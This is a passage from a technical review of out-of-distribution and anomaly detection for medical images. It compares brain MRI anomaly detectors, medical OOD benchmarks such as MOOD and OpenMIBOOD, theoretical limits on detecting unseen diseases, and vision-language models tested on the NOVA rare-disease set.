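| MS, T2 | 0.205 / 0.172 | 0.128 / 0.104 | 0.048 / 0.031 | 0.058 / 0.015 |
| White matter lesions, T1 | 0.130 / 0.109 | 0.062 / 0.052 | 0.032 / 0.016 | 0.074 / 0.049 |

Disyre did best overall and ANDi second, but FAE, a feature-based method, did much better than both on tumours in T1 scans. Fixing the threshold in advance lowered scores only a little for large lesions, but could lower them by more than half for small ones, as it did for PatchCore on MS.

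Even the results with fixed thresholds are somewhat optimistic, because the validation scans contained the same four kinds of lesion as the test scans. Frotscher and colleagues also used the validation scans to choose the best version of each network. This is fair for comparing methods, but a hospital can't tune a threshold on a disease it hasn't encountered.

The type of scan may matter more than the network. Meissen and colleagues tested their bright-voxel method on FLAIR scans from the same public collection of white matter lesions, and it had a Dice score of 0.457 over most of the brain. The best of the eight methods reached 0.130 on the collection's T1 scans, where these lesions are much harder to see. Both scores use tuned thresholds.

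### How Disyre and ANDi work

Disyre trains a network to restore healthy scans that have been given synthetic damage. To damage a scan, it picks a random shape, such as a sphere or a box, then distorts it and softens its edges. Inside the shape, it blends in a patch from another scan and makes one type of tissue brighter or darker. The damage varies in severity, like the noise in a diffusion model, and the network learns to predict the undamaged scan. The trained network should then repair real lesions in the same way.

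This partly avoids the central difficulty. Training rewards the network for removing foreign patches and leaving everything else unchanged, so the network doesn't need to be weak to avoid copying a lesion.

ANDi is a diffusion model that never rebuilds the whole image. The software adds noise to the scan, and for a range of noise levels it computes two versions of the next, slightly cleaner image. One is the network's prediction. The other comes from an exact formula that uses the original scan. The squared difference d between them should be large where the scan departs from healthy anatomy. ANDi combines the differences from n noise levels with a geometric mean:

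A = (d_1 × d_2 × … × d_n)^(1/n)

This favours voxels that look wrong at every level. Three differences of 0.3 give 0.3, but differences of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.88 give only 0.04, although both sets have an ordinary average of 0.3. The training noise has coarse and fine components, which helps with large, smooth lesions.

Frotscher developed ANDi, which could have biased the ranking, although the team invited the other methods' lead authors to check its versions of their code. Disyre also randomly stretches, mirrors and recolours its training images, and it did worse in a follow-up test without these changes. Nobody tried the changes on the other methods, so some of Disyre's lead may come from them rather than from the artificial lesions.

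### Scanners, age, sex and more data

Frotscher and colleagues grouped the stroke patients by total lesion size to compare familiar and unfamiliar scanners fairly. In the quarter with the largest lesions, Disyre and ANDi did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners. The feature-based methods apart from FAE were hardly affected, but their scores were already low. On unfamiliar scanners, Disyre's Dice score of 0.384 was still more than twice that of any feature-based method.

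The type of scanner also affects the rate of false alarms in healthy people. PatchCore wrongly marked 0.03% of voxels in one healthy group from a familiar type of scanner and 1.8% in a group from older, weaker scanners. Disyre's rates were 0.04% and 0.08% in the same groups, and 0.2% in a third. Even 0.04% of a 1.3-litre brain would be about half a cubic centimetre, or five times the size of the average lesion in the Ljubljana MS data.

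In 725 scans from a study of healthy ageing, all eight methods raised more false alarms in older people. This is probably because brains change with age, and more than half of the training scans came from two projects on children and young adults. All eight also marked more voxels in men than in women, though the study doesn't establish why. On T1 scans, Disyre marked 0.14% of voxels in men and 0.10% in women, while FAE marked 1.05% and 0.60%. A higher threshold for older people would even out the false alarms, but it would also hide more of their real lesions.

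Training on more healthy scans made little difference. When Frotscher and colleagues cut the training set to 92 scans, 3% of the original, nearly every method they retrained had about the same Dice score as before. Baur and colleagues had seen some methods improve as they went from about 11 scans to 110, so the benefit may level off at around a hundred. Frotscher and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are the bottleneck, not the amount of data. But their test used the validation scans and healthy people from a familiar scanner, so it can't show whether more varied data would reduce the problems with new scanners and older patients.

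The choice of training scans can change which method performs better. In Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee's tests, REFLECT's Dice score was 0.042 lower than a diffusion model's when both were trained on the same T2 scans. It was 0.100 higher when both were trained on a broader set that included T1 scans and data from MOOD, an anomaly-detection competition.

### Comparing features and training on artificial lesions

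Feature-based methods judge a scan by features from a neural network rather than by the brightness of each voxel. PatchCore, for example, runs healthy scans through a network trained on everyday photographs and stores the features of small patches. It then scores each patch of a new scan by how far its features are from the closest stored match. FAE instead reconstructs the features with an autoencoder.

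Feature-based methods are poor at finding small lesions, probably in part because their feature maps are coarse. UniAD, which Frotscher and colleagues tested, divides a slice into 14 × 14 cells, each about 16 mm wide, whereas the average Ljubljana lesion is about 6 mm across. Coarseness can't be the whole explanation, since FAE has 4 mm cells and also did badly on MS. An earlier benchmark ranked feature-based methods first, and Frotscher and colleagues attribute the reversal to rapid progress in reconstruction. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also found that their one feature-based method did worse, with a Dice score of 0.17 at a threshold where the three other methods scored about 0.5.

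Another option is to paste artificial lesions into healthy scans and train an ordinary segmentation network to outline them. *Combining Reconstruction-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Supervised Segmentation for Brain MRIs* reports that this doesn't generalise well to real disease and proposes adding reconstruction. Pinon and colleagues explain that the approach is weak because the artificial lesions have to resemble the real ones, and nobody knows in advance what those will look like.

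Disyre combines artificial lesions with reconstruction. Its results suggest that very varied artificial lesions can cover a lot of real disease, but the method depends on the same guess about what lesions look like. That guess may have been wrong for tumours on T1 scans, where Disyre scored poorly.

### Whether an anomaly map can protect a diagnostic model

The first problem is that an abnormal scan is not necessarily out-of-distribution. A model that classifies brain tumours is trained on thousands of them, so a scan with a tumour is an ordinary input for it, but a network trained only on healthy brains will still flag that scan. If the system abstained on every flagged scan, it would give no result for the patients it was built to help.

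Comparing the map with the diagnosis would make more sense. If the model classifies a brain as normal but the map shows a large abnormal area, a radiologist should review the scan. None of these studies tested this comparison.

As with an uncertainty map, the software has to reduce the anomaly map to a single number. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee tested how well such scores separated slices with tumour from slices without, using scans of tumour patients. The three reconstruction methods had AUROCs of 0.887 to 0.907. Measuring how much brain was in the slice gave 0.884, because tumours tend to appear in the large middle slices. REFLECT's slice AUROC was 0.915 even when a software error scrambled the positions in its maps. The maps do contain information about each patient, since swapping in another patient's map made the scores much worse. But a good AUROC for whole slices is weak evidence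 that a detector has found the disease.

The volume of false alarms varies widely between patients. When thresholds were set on 24 other patients to allow an average of 20 cm³ of false alarms, 16% to 30% of the test patients had more than 20 cm³, depending on the method. One scan had 604 cm³, close to half the volume of a brain. Stricter thresholds cut the share of patients above 20 cm³ to 3–10%, but lowered the Dice score by 0.05 to 0.12.

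Another option is to check whether the scan's compressed code is unusual, instead of using the map. This doesn't work with an ordinary VAE. *A Study of Representational Properties of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (Das, Palla and colleagues, 2022) found that the VAE's codes for tumour scans were mixed in with those for healthy ones. Codes from Glow, the generative model whose likelihoods were misleading, separated the two groups better, but the groups still overlapped.

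An anomaly map that flags nothing is weak evidence that a scan is normal. The three reconstruction methods found more than 90% of the large tumour lesions but at most 12 of the 165 small ones. They missed largely the same lesions, so running all three would add little. These results are also for tumours, which are often used as a test case in this field. Mahé and colleagues note that even leading models do much worse on NOVA, a test with rare diseases.

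An anomaly map is therefore better suited to prompting a second look than to clearing a scan for automatic diagnosis. Unlike scores from features or logits, it lets a radiologist see which part of the brain caused the alarm and quickly dismiss it if it's only an unusually deep fold.

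## Comparative benchmarks of detectors on medical images

Most detectors described so far come with tests that their own developers designed. A benchmark runs many detectors on the same images. Its builders train a model on an ID task, such as recognising chest diseases, and set some ID images aside. They also collect several OOD sets, often graded by how much they differ from the ID images. Each detector gives every image one score. From these scores, the builders compute the detector's AUROC or FPR@95 for each OOD set against the same set-aside ID images, then average over the OOD sets.

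The table lists the main benchmarks for medical images. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models that compare an image with written descriptions. *DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors on images from inside the digestive tract. The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD) is a contest that began in 2020.

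| Benchmark | ID data | Shifts | Methods | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2020 | Chest X-rays, retinal photographs, lymph node tissue | Unrelated images, wrong preparation, unseen conditions | 16 | Unseen chest diseases at chance level |
| MOOD, from 2020 | Brain MRI, abdominal CT | Mostly artificial anomalies | Contest entries | Results vary widely by type of anomaly |
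| Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2023 | Chest CT, brain MRI | Scanner, patients, body region, artificial faults | 6, plus histograms | Histograms best, with a mean FPR@95 of 0.25 |
| Gutbrod and colleagues, 2025 | Tumour tissue, surgical video, brain MRI | From new scanners to other organs | 24 | Multi-layer Mahalanobis distance best, with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.961 |
| Ju and colleagues, 2025 | Retinal photographs, lung tissue, chest X-rays | Unseen diseases, new modality or organ, everyday photographs | 7 models, several scores | No score best on every shift |
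| Anthony and colleagues, 2026 | Chest X-rays, skin lesions, industrial parts | Ink, colour charts, artificial squares | 40 | Results depend on the colour of the foreign object |
| Yue and colleagues, 2026 | Normal endoscopy images | Disease and treatment | 12 | Ranking depends on the network |

### Three use cases from 2020

Cao and colleagues sorted bad inputs into three use cases by cause. In use case 1, the image is unrelated to the task, such as a hand X-ray given to a chest model. In use case 2, someone has prepared the image incorrectly, such as by taking a lateral film instead of a frontal one. In use case 3, the image is fine but shows a condition missing from the training data.

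The benchmark covered all the use cases for frontal chest films, lateral chest films and retinal photographs, but only use cases 1 and 2 for lymph node tissue. Many methods did well on those two use cases for every image type except the tissue. On unseen diseases in chest films, no method was significantly more accurate than chance across all the repeated trials.

The contrast is partly due to where the images came from. For the frontal model, the incorrectly prepared films came from a different public collection than the training films, so a detector could have succeeded by recognising the collection. The films showing unseen diseases came from the same collection as the training films. But the lateral model's films all came from one collection in both use cases, and the result was similar, so differences between collections can't be the whole explanation.

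The most accurate method on average was an ordinary binary classifier trained on the diagnostic model's features for both ID and OOD images. Cao and colleagues trained and tested it on different OOD datasets. For the frontal model's use case 1, they divided the foreign images into 14 groups by source and body part, trained on three groups and tested on the other 11. They suspect that the variety of those three groups explains much of the classifier's success.

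### The MOOD challenge

MOOD tests detectors on their own, without a diagnostic model. Contestants receive 800 brain MRI scans and 550 abdominal CT scans, and build a detector that scores each scan as a whole and each voxel in it. The test set contains normal scans, natural anomalies and artificial ones. The organisers keep the test set secret so that nobody can tailor a method to its anomalies.

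Contestants can still guess what artificial anomalies look like. The top entries in recent years cut patches from scans, pasted them elsewhere and trained a network to outline them. Such a network may learn to spot the edges of the patch instead of abnormal anatomy. For this reason, *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) added smooth-edged anomalies to its validation set to confirm that methods trained on sharp edges fail to generalise to smooth ones.

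For the 2023 edition, the organisers released three example anomalies per body region, each a sphere of uniform brightness inserted into a scan. Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2023), in *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, based the first half of their entry on these examples. A uniform sphere creates a spike in the brightness histogram, so their software flags any brightness value that is far more common than in the training scans. The method uses no knowledge of anatomy, and real abnormalities in the head are rarely uniform spheres.

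A diffusion model then checked the scans without a spike. In the team's own tests, it easily detected blur and uneven brightness but had trouble detecting stretched anatomy, swapped patches and blacked-out slices.

Evidence conflicts on whether success in MOOD carries over to other tests. Frolova and colleagues, whose histogram method came second at scoring whole scans in 2022, rebuilt the winning entry and measured an AUROC of only 0.56 on their own CT tests. But in a later study by Vasiliuk and colleagues, an overlapping team, a version of the winning approach had the best average FPR@95 of any method on CT, at 0.36. A detector with that FPR@95 must have an AUROC of at least 0.6, so the two results can't come from the same detector on the same scans, and the 0.56 is only weak evidence that success in MOOD doesn't carry over.

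### Thirteen tests on CT and MRI

Vasiliuk and colleagues wanted tests closer to hospital conditions. Their two ID tasks were outlining lung nodules on chest CT and vestibular schwannomas (benign tumours near the inner ear) on brain MRI. Seven of the 13 OOD sets were real scans that differed from the ID scans in scanner, patients or body region. The other six were ID scans with artificial faults such as noise or motion.

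The best method not designed for segmentation was G-ODIN, a network with a modified output layer. The best one designed for it compresses the segmentation network's features by singular value decomposition (SVD) and measures the distance to the nearest training scan. Both did worse on average than the brightness histograms described earlier. The last column repeats the calculation with only the seven sets of real scans:

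| Method | Mean FPR@95, all sets | Mean FPR@95, real scans only |
|---|---|---|
| Histograms, nearest neighbour | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| SVD of features | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| MOOD-winning approach | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| G-ODIN | 0.59 | 0.36 |

Without the artificial faults, the SVD method slightly outperforms the histograms. Vasiliuk and colleagues criticise MOOD for relying on artificial anomalies, but their own main ranking depends on them. Their broader conclusion still holds, because wrongly accepting 22% of OOD scans is still poor.

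They also checked whether any test had a trivial solution. One baseline used only the total volume that the model had outlined as tumour, and flagged scans where it was unusually large or small. It flagged every healthy brain and 99% of those with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Good results on these two sets are therefore weak evidence that a detector can judge an image. Flagging the healthy brains may not be useful anyway, because an empty outline is the correct output for them.

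### OpenMIBOOD

Gutbrod and colleagues built the OpenMIBOOD benchmark from 14 datasets in three fields of medicine. It covers only post-hoc detectors, which work with an existing classifier without retraining it.

| Field | ID task | Covariate-shifted ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Recognise dividing tumour cells and lookalikes | Other scanners | Other tumour types, some from dogs | Cell samples with other stains |
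| Surgical video | Identify the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Smoke | Other instruments, operations and species | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Brain MRI | Separate healthy people from those with Alzheimer's disease | T2 scans, another scanner | Stroke, tumours, CT | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

They ranked the 24 detectors by near-OOD AUROC, averaged over the three fields. They chose near-OOD because a missed image of this kind could plausibly lead to a misdiagnosis. These are the five best and two well-known scores from the lower half:

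| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
| Residual | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.967 | 0.798 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
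| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.488 |

Performance varied widely between fields, which the averages don't show. ViM was almost perfect on brain scans but not much better than chance on tissue, where only the top-ranked detector scored above 0.66.

Gutbrod and colleagues caution that the winning detector's results may be misleading, because its early layers pick up differences in edges and colours, and most of the near-OOD sets differ from the ID images in these as well as in content. Its AUROC was only 0.715 on the tumour type they examined from the same scanner and laboratory as the ID slides.

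The winning multi-layer method also relied on data that a hospital may not be able to provide. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors on validation images from the same near-OOD datasets that supplied the test images. For most detectors, this meant choosing a few settings, but the multi-layer method also fits a weight for each layer by logistic regression on ID and OOD images. It therefore resembles the classifier that won Cao and colleagues' benchmark, except that Cao and colleagues used separate OOD datasets for training and testing.

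Still, the weights worked on datasets not used for tuning, with AUROCs of 0.992 for tissue from other scanners and at least 0.985 for far-OOD images in all three fields. It remains unknown how well the method would do if the tuning images contained only strokes, for example, and the test images only tumours.

### A test video that may be stranger than the smoke

Many detectors scored well below chance on the smoky surgical frames, including softmax confidence (AUROC 0.320) and nearest neighbours (0.341). Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the smoke often being faint and away from the instrument, in areas that have little influence on the classifier. This would explain AUROCs near chance (0.5), but not near 0.3.

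Another possible cause is how the videos were divided. The ID test frames all come from one operation that was not in the training set. The smoky test frames come from five operations, four of which supplied training frames. Many smoky frames therefore show the same patients and organs as the training set, while the ID frames show a new patient. A detector that rates the ID frames as more unusual than the smoky ones may be measuring similarity to the training set correctly.

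The same problem could affect every surgical result, because all of them use that one video as the ID test set. It may partly explain why the surgical grades don't match the difficulty. ViM's AUROC was 0.811 for near-OOD surgery but 0.553 for the far-OOD sets, which should have been easier. Using several ID test videos from different patients would make these results much easier to interpret.

### Rankings that don't transfer from everyday photographs

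Gutbrod and colleagues compared their rankings with results on the everyday photographs in ImageNet. Detectors that use features tended to do better on medical images, while those that use logits or probabilities tended to do better on photographs. ViM, which uses both features and logits, came closest to working well on both kinds of image, but its AUROC on ImageNet was only 0.721. Cao and colleagues had similarly reported in 2020 that their best methods were almost the opposite of those in an earlier benchmark on photographs, although the two benchmarks used the same code for the methods they had in common.

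A developer who picks a detector from a leaderboard based on photographs may therefore pick one that works poorly on medical images. The reason is less clear. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the features of in-distribution medical images form tighter groups because the images vary less in brightness and medical classifiers have fewer classes, but they haven't tested this explanation.

Softmax confidence can outperform feature-based detectors on medical images. Yue and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.903 for softmax confidence on endoscopy images, compared with 0.841 for the Mahalanobis distance. Softmax confidence was at chance for the surgical classifier in OpenMIBOOD, even though both classifiers were ResNet-18 networks.

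### Vision-language models as detectors

All the detectors in OpenMIBOOD start from a classifier trained on a fixed list of classes. Ju and colleagues instead tested CLIP-type vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with several text descriptions, such as "a fundus image showing diabetic retinopathy", and choosing the closest. To detect OOD images, the software applies softmax to the similarities between the image and the descriptions, and flags the image as possibly OOD if the largest resulting value is low.

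They tried two improvements. One replaces the short texts with detailed descriptions, written by ChatGPT, that mention signs such as bleeding in the retina. The other, LoCoOp, adjusts the model using a small number of ID images. For FLAIR, a model specialised in retinal images, the AUROCs were as follows. The ID classes were healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy:

| Method | Other eye diseases | Ultra-wide-field images | Everyday photographs |
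|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts | 0.539 | 0.424 | 0.764 |
| Detailed texts | 0.667 | 0.877 | 0.824 |
| LoCoOp | 0.726 | 0.523 | 0.921 |
| LoCoOp with detailed texts | 0.741 | 0.624 | 0.883 |

Each column has a different best method, though the two LoCoOp versions are close. The detailed texts doubled the AUROC for ultra-wide-field images, which come from a different kind of camera. However, with UniMedCLIP, a general medical model, adding one level of detail lowered the AUROC for everyday photographs from 0.629 to 0.133. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models assign nearly all such photographs to a single disease with high confidence.

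Models that were good at diagnosis were not necessarily good at detecting out-of-distribution images. With short texts, FLAIR had an AUROC of 0.943 for telling diabetic retinopathy from healthy eyes but was barely above chance at detecting other eye diseases. A version of CLIP without medical specialisation was no better than chance at recognising diabetic retinopathy (0.500), yet it had an AUROC of 0.998 for detecting everyday photographs. A detector can therefore succeed on everyday photographs without being able to interpret medical images.

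The ID and OOD sets contained at most 300 images each. The best number of levels of detail differed between models, so a hospital would have to find the right number for its own model, which again requires OOD examples.

### The network and the mix of test images

Yue and colleagues' results show how much the underlying network matters. They treated normal endoscopy images as ID and images of disease or treatment as OOD, and ran each detector with two networks. One was ResNet-18 and the other was DeiT, a transformer. These are the AUROCs on their two datasets:

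| Detector | Kvasir-v2, ResNet-18 | Kvasir-v2, DeiT | GastroVision, ResNet-18 | GastroVision, DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.903 | 0.871 | 0.669 | 0.700 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.841 | 0.945 | 0.659 | 0.757 |
| ViM | 0.906 | 0.939 | 0.727 | 0.767 |
| DBMF | 0.921 | 0.946 | 0.815 | 0.858 |

On Kvasir-v2, the Mahalanobis distance was the worst of the 11 existing detectors with ResNet-18 and the best with DeiT. OpenMIBOOD uses one network per task, so it can't show such a reversal.

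DBMF, the team's own detector, combines the Mahalanobis distance with a comparison to text and came first in all four columns. Its lead over the plain Mahalanobis distance is negligible in the second column but larger on GastroVision. The team took the other detectors' results from an earlier paper. They also split the images only into training and test sets, so it is unclear how they weighted DBMF's two parts without using the test images.

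An easy set of OOD images can make almost any detector look good. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) tested its detector on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays. The detector was 99% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 2%, but one error in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. The test included no brain CT or damaged MRI scans. The paper acknowledges the small test set and the lack of near-OOD images.

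Even a detail like the colour of ink can change the outcome of a benchmark. Anthony and colleagues ran 40 detectors with 3,795 combinations of settings. On skin lesions, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. Detectors that use features lost more performance on average than those that use confidence when the colour of the foreign object differed from that of the lesions. A benchmark with mostly black ink would therefore put feature-based detectors at a disadvantage, even if its designers did not intend this.

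To make sure that colour was the cause, Anthony and colleagues took photographs containing colour charts and recoloured only the chart, so the camera, the patient and the rest of the picture stayed the same. Most of the other benchmarks compare images from different collections, which differ in many ways, and a detector can succeed by responding to any of those differences. Pairs of images that differ in one respect show whether a detector responds to that difference, but they can't show how often that kind of change occurs in a hospital.

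## Why detectors catch foreign images but miss unseen diseases

A detector can do well on a benchmark without responding to disease at all. The best evidence for this comes from the tumour-cell images in OpenMIBOOD, the benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, because each set there differs from the ID images in known ways. These are the AUROCs of the overall winner, the Mahalanobis distance at several layers:

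| What differs from the ID images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mainly the scanner (two sets) | 0.986 and 0.998 |
| Tumour type, species, scanner and hospital | 0.990 |
| Only the tumour type (two sets) | 0.715 and 0.738 |

Changing the scanner alone is enough for almost perfect detection, so the 0.990 is no evidence that the detector responds to the tumour or the species. When only the tumour type changes, the detector misranks more than a quarter of the pairs, even though Gutbrod and colleagues tuned it partly on images of the same tumour types. The ID test images come from only five slides, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

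Most other detectors did badly in both situations. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.541 when everything differed and 0.602 on the first of the two sets where only the tumour type differed. The winning detector's lead therefore comes mostly from detecting unfamiliar scanners and stains.

### Small lesions in large averages

Many scores are averages over the whole image, but a disease often changes only a small part of it. Suppose a network reconstructs healthy tissue with an average error of 1. A lesion that covers 1% of the pixels and has triple the error raises the mean to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02. A new scanner that adds 10% to the error everywhere raises the mean to 1.10, although the change may not affect the diagnosis.

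How well a detector picks up a rise of 0.02 depends on how much mean errors vary among healthy people. If those errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the AUROC is about 0.61 for the lesion and 0.92 for the new scanner, because ordinary variation between patients hides the lesion's effect much more than the scanner's.

Some segmentation scores use the highest local value instead of the average. This helps detect small lesions but gives healthy tissue more chances to cause a false alarm. If a scan has 100 independent regions with normally distributed errors, the highest error in a healthy scan is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 regions, it is about 3.9, and a lesion's error has to exceed that to stand out.

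The same dilution happens in distance scores. If a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 across the training images, and a disease shifts one feature by 5 standard deviations, a detector that measured only that feature would almost never miss the disease. But the squared Mahalanobis distance adds up all 512 features, and their normal variation hides most of the shift, so the AUROC is only about 0.7. A scanner that shifts every feature by half a standard deviation gives an AUROC of about 0.99.

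Li and colleagues, who argue that standard detectors are designed to address the wrong questions, measured this effect on everyday photographs. Using four networks, they restricted the detector to the directions in feature space that best separated the ID images from a particular OOD set. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one OOD set made detection of others worse. A hospital can't choose the right directions for a disease it has never seen.

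### Information that the network discards

The detector may also have nothing to find, because training doesn't push a network to keep information that its task doesn't need. Gutbrod and colleagues give this explanation for why many detectors missed surgical smoke. For one smoky frame, they mapped the pixels that influenced their instrument classifier and found that it relied mostly on the area around the instrument. They expect an organ classifier to react more strongly to smoke, since smoke can hide an organ.

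The pacemaker experiment by Anthony and Kamnitsas is better evidence, because the smoky and smoke-free test frames mostly show different patients. Pacemakers were much easier to detect from an earlier layer of their network than from the last hidden layer, so the later layers removed most of the information about them.

To estimate how much information the last layer retains for telling ID from OOD images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its features for both. A real detector can't train on the OOD images it will have to catch, yet even with this advantage the classifier couldn't fully separate the harder OOD sets. Its error stayed above 5% even for a very large network trained on images from across the internet. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That slightly overstates the result, since a non-linear classifier might do better, and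 a detector can also use earlier layers. But the OpenMIBOOD results suggest that earlier layers help more with detecting unfamiliar scanners than unfamiliar tumours.

### Diseases that share features with known classes

An unseen disease can also produce the same features as a class the model was trained on, like the dogs that Li and colleagues' network couldn't distinguish from cats. In OpenMIBOOD, an Alzheimer's model's outputs for the "cognitively normal" class were nearly identical for ID scans and scans of people with strokes. "No Alzheimer's" may even be the right answer for many of these patients. But a score based on the outputs can't reveal the stroke, and a doctor might take the answer to mean that the brain is healthy.

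Detectors also commonly flag ID images as OOD. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is unsure which label to give even though the photographs are ID. Li and colleagues found that scores based on uncertainty separated such photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A chest film with both lung opacity and pleural effusion could cause the same problem in a model that must choose one. If a hospital lowers the threshold to catch more unseen diseases, it will also flag more patients who have two familiar ones.

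### Whether OOD detection can be learned at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examine whether enough ID training data can guarantee a detector close to the best possible one, whatever OOD data it is later given. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this in general.

One obstacle is that ID and OOD images can overlap. For example, a very small pneumothorax may produce a film that could equally well belong to a healthy person. The best decision on that film depends on how common each kind of patient is, and ID training data contain no information about the unseen disease. Fang and colleagues find that learning is possible under some conditions, such as when ID and OOD images never overlap, the number of possible images is finite and the family of models is flexible enough. Knee X-rays given to a chest model plausibly meet the first condition,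 but images of early or mild disease often won't.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is OOD are

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [p(OOD) / p(ID)]

Even a perfect model of the training images gives only p(x | ID). The detector also needs p(x | OOD), which describes what unfamiliar images look like.

They illustrate this with images reduced to a single number. ID images follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD images one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best detector treats larger numbers as more suspicious and has an AUROC of about 0.92. A detector based on the exact ID curve, but with no information about where the OOD images lie, has to treat −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, and its AUROC is about 0.86. The loss is small here because the shift can only be up or down. In the example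 with 512 features, not knowing the direction was enough to hide a very large shift.

These arguments rule out a guarantee that a detector will work, but it can still work very well if the OOD images differ from the training images in ways it measures. Foreign images usually differ in many ways at once, so a check for knee X-rays can still be useful. But the theory makes it unreasonable to expect that a better formula applied to the same features will solve the problem of unseen diseases.

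### Proposed remedies

Li and colleagues tested several common remedies on everyday images. Combining features with logits, as ViM does, helped on only some datasets. Larger networks with broader training did better, though performance on the hardest cases improved slowly.

Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A chest model with such a class might likewise recognise diseases similar to its "anything else" examples but mislabel a disease that resembles one of its known classes.

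Outlier exposure trains the model to be uncertain about a collection of foreign images. It improved detection in most tests with new classes but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. This would make it a poor choice for a hospital that changes scanners more often than it sees a new disease.

They also reject ensembles and related methods that measure uncertainty about a model's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, because the data determine the parameters more closely, so detection should get worse, as it did in their experiment. However, they applied the method only to a final linear layer for three classes, whose few parameters are easy to estimate. A whole network's predictions could remain uncertain far from its training data, even with many ID images. This objection is stronger for foreign images than for diseases that look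 almost like known ones.

A more promising approach is to look for something abnormal within the image rather than test whether the whole image is unusual. General vision-language models, which answer in text, may have an advantage here because their training isn't limited to one diagnosis.

### NOVA and 281 rare conditions

*NOVA* (Bercea, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 906 brain MRI scans from Eurorad, an online teaching collection. The scans cover 281 diagnoses and a wide range of scanners and settings. Two readers marked the abnormal areas with boxes, and a senior neuroradiologist settled 247 persistent disagreements. Models have to find the abnormality, describe the image and name the disease.

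The test scores boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box that has the right size but lies half a width too far to the left has an IoU of 1/3. Mean average precision at 30% (mAP@30) counts a box as correct if its IoU with the readers' box is at least 0.3. The software goes through a model's boxes from most to least confident, computes the share that are correct so far as the boxes match more of the lesions, and averages that share. A model that finds every lesion without false boxes gets 100%.

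The three models in the original localisation test had mAP@30 scores between 20.2% and 37.7%. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, found 406 of the 1,068 marked lesions and drew 672 false boxes. Its score fell to 24.5% when a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct. Later papers sometimes wrongly report this 24.5% as the lowest mAP@30 score.

The models had even more trouble naming the diseases, although this part of the test gave them the patient's history and an expert's description of the image. GPT-4o did best, ranking the right diagnosis first in 24.2% of cases. Each model's diagnoses covered only about 30% of those in the dataset, because the models repeated a smaller set of names. In the published abstract, Bercea and colleagues report that models trailed resident radiologists by about 20% in reasoning and 40% in describing the images.

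BrReMark, a model trained mostly on tumours and strokes, performed much worse on NOVA, a test set of less familiar brain diseases (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink*). The model draws a box around a suspicious area, then processes the image again with the box marked before giving a diagnosis. Its mAP@30 fell from 64.9% on its own test set to 33.1% on NOVA, and its diagnostic accuracy fell from 45.3% to 10.4%. NOVA's scans also come from other sources and were made with a wide range of settings, so the new diseases may not account for the whole drop. But only the NOVA questions included the patient's history, which should have made diagnosis easier.

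BrReMark also inserted artificial lesions into some of the training images. This raised mAP@30 on NOVA from 29.9% to 33.1% and cut false boxes from 388 to 285. Diagnostic accuracy did not improve; it was 11.5% without the artificial lesions and 10.4% with them. This is to be expected, since training on artificial lesions can teach a model to locate an abnormality but not to identify the rare disease that caused it.

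### Healthy references and viewing tools

A radiologist has seen thousands of normal brains, and in *Wasserstein-Aligned Localisation for VLM-Based Distributional OOD Detection in Medical Imaging*, Kainz, Mueller and colleagues (2026) try to make up for the model's lack of that experience. Their method, WALDO, shows the model a patient's scan next to a healthy one and asks for the differences. It repeats this with five healthy scans and combines the model's bounding boxes. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, mAP@30 rose from 36.4% to 43.5%.

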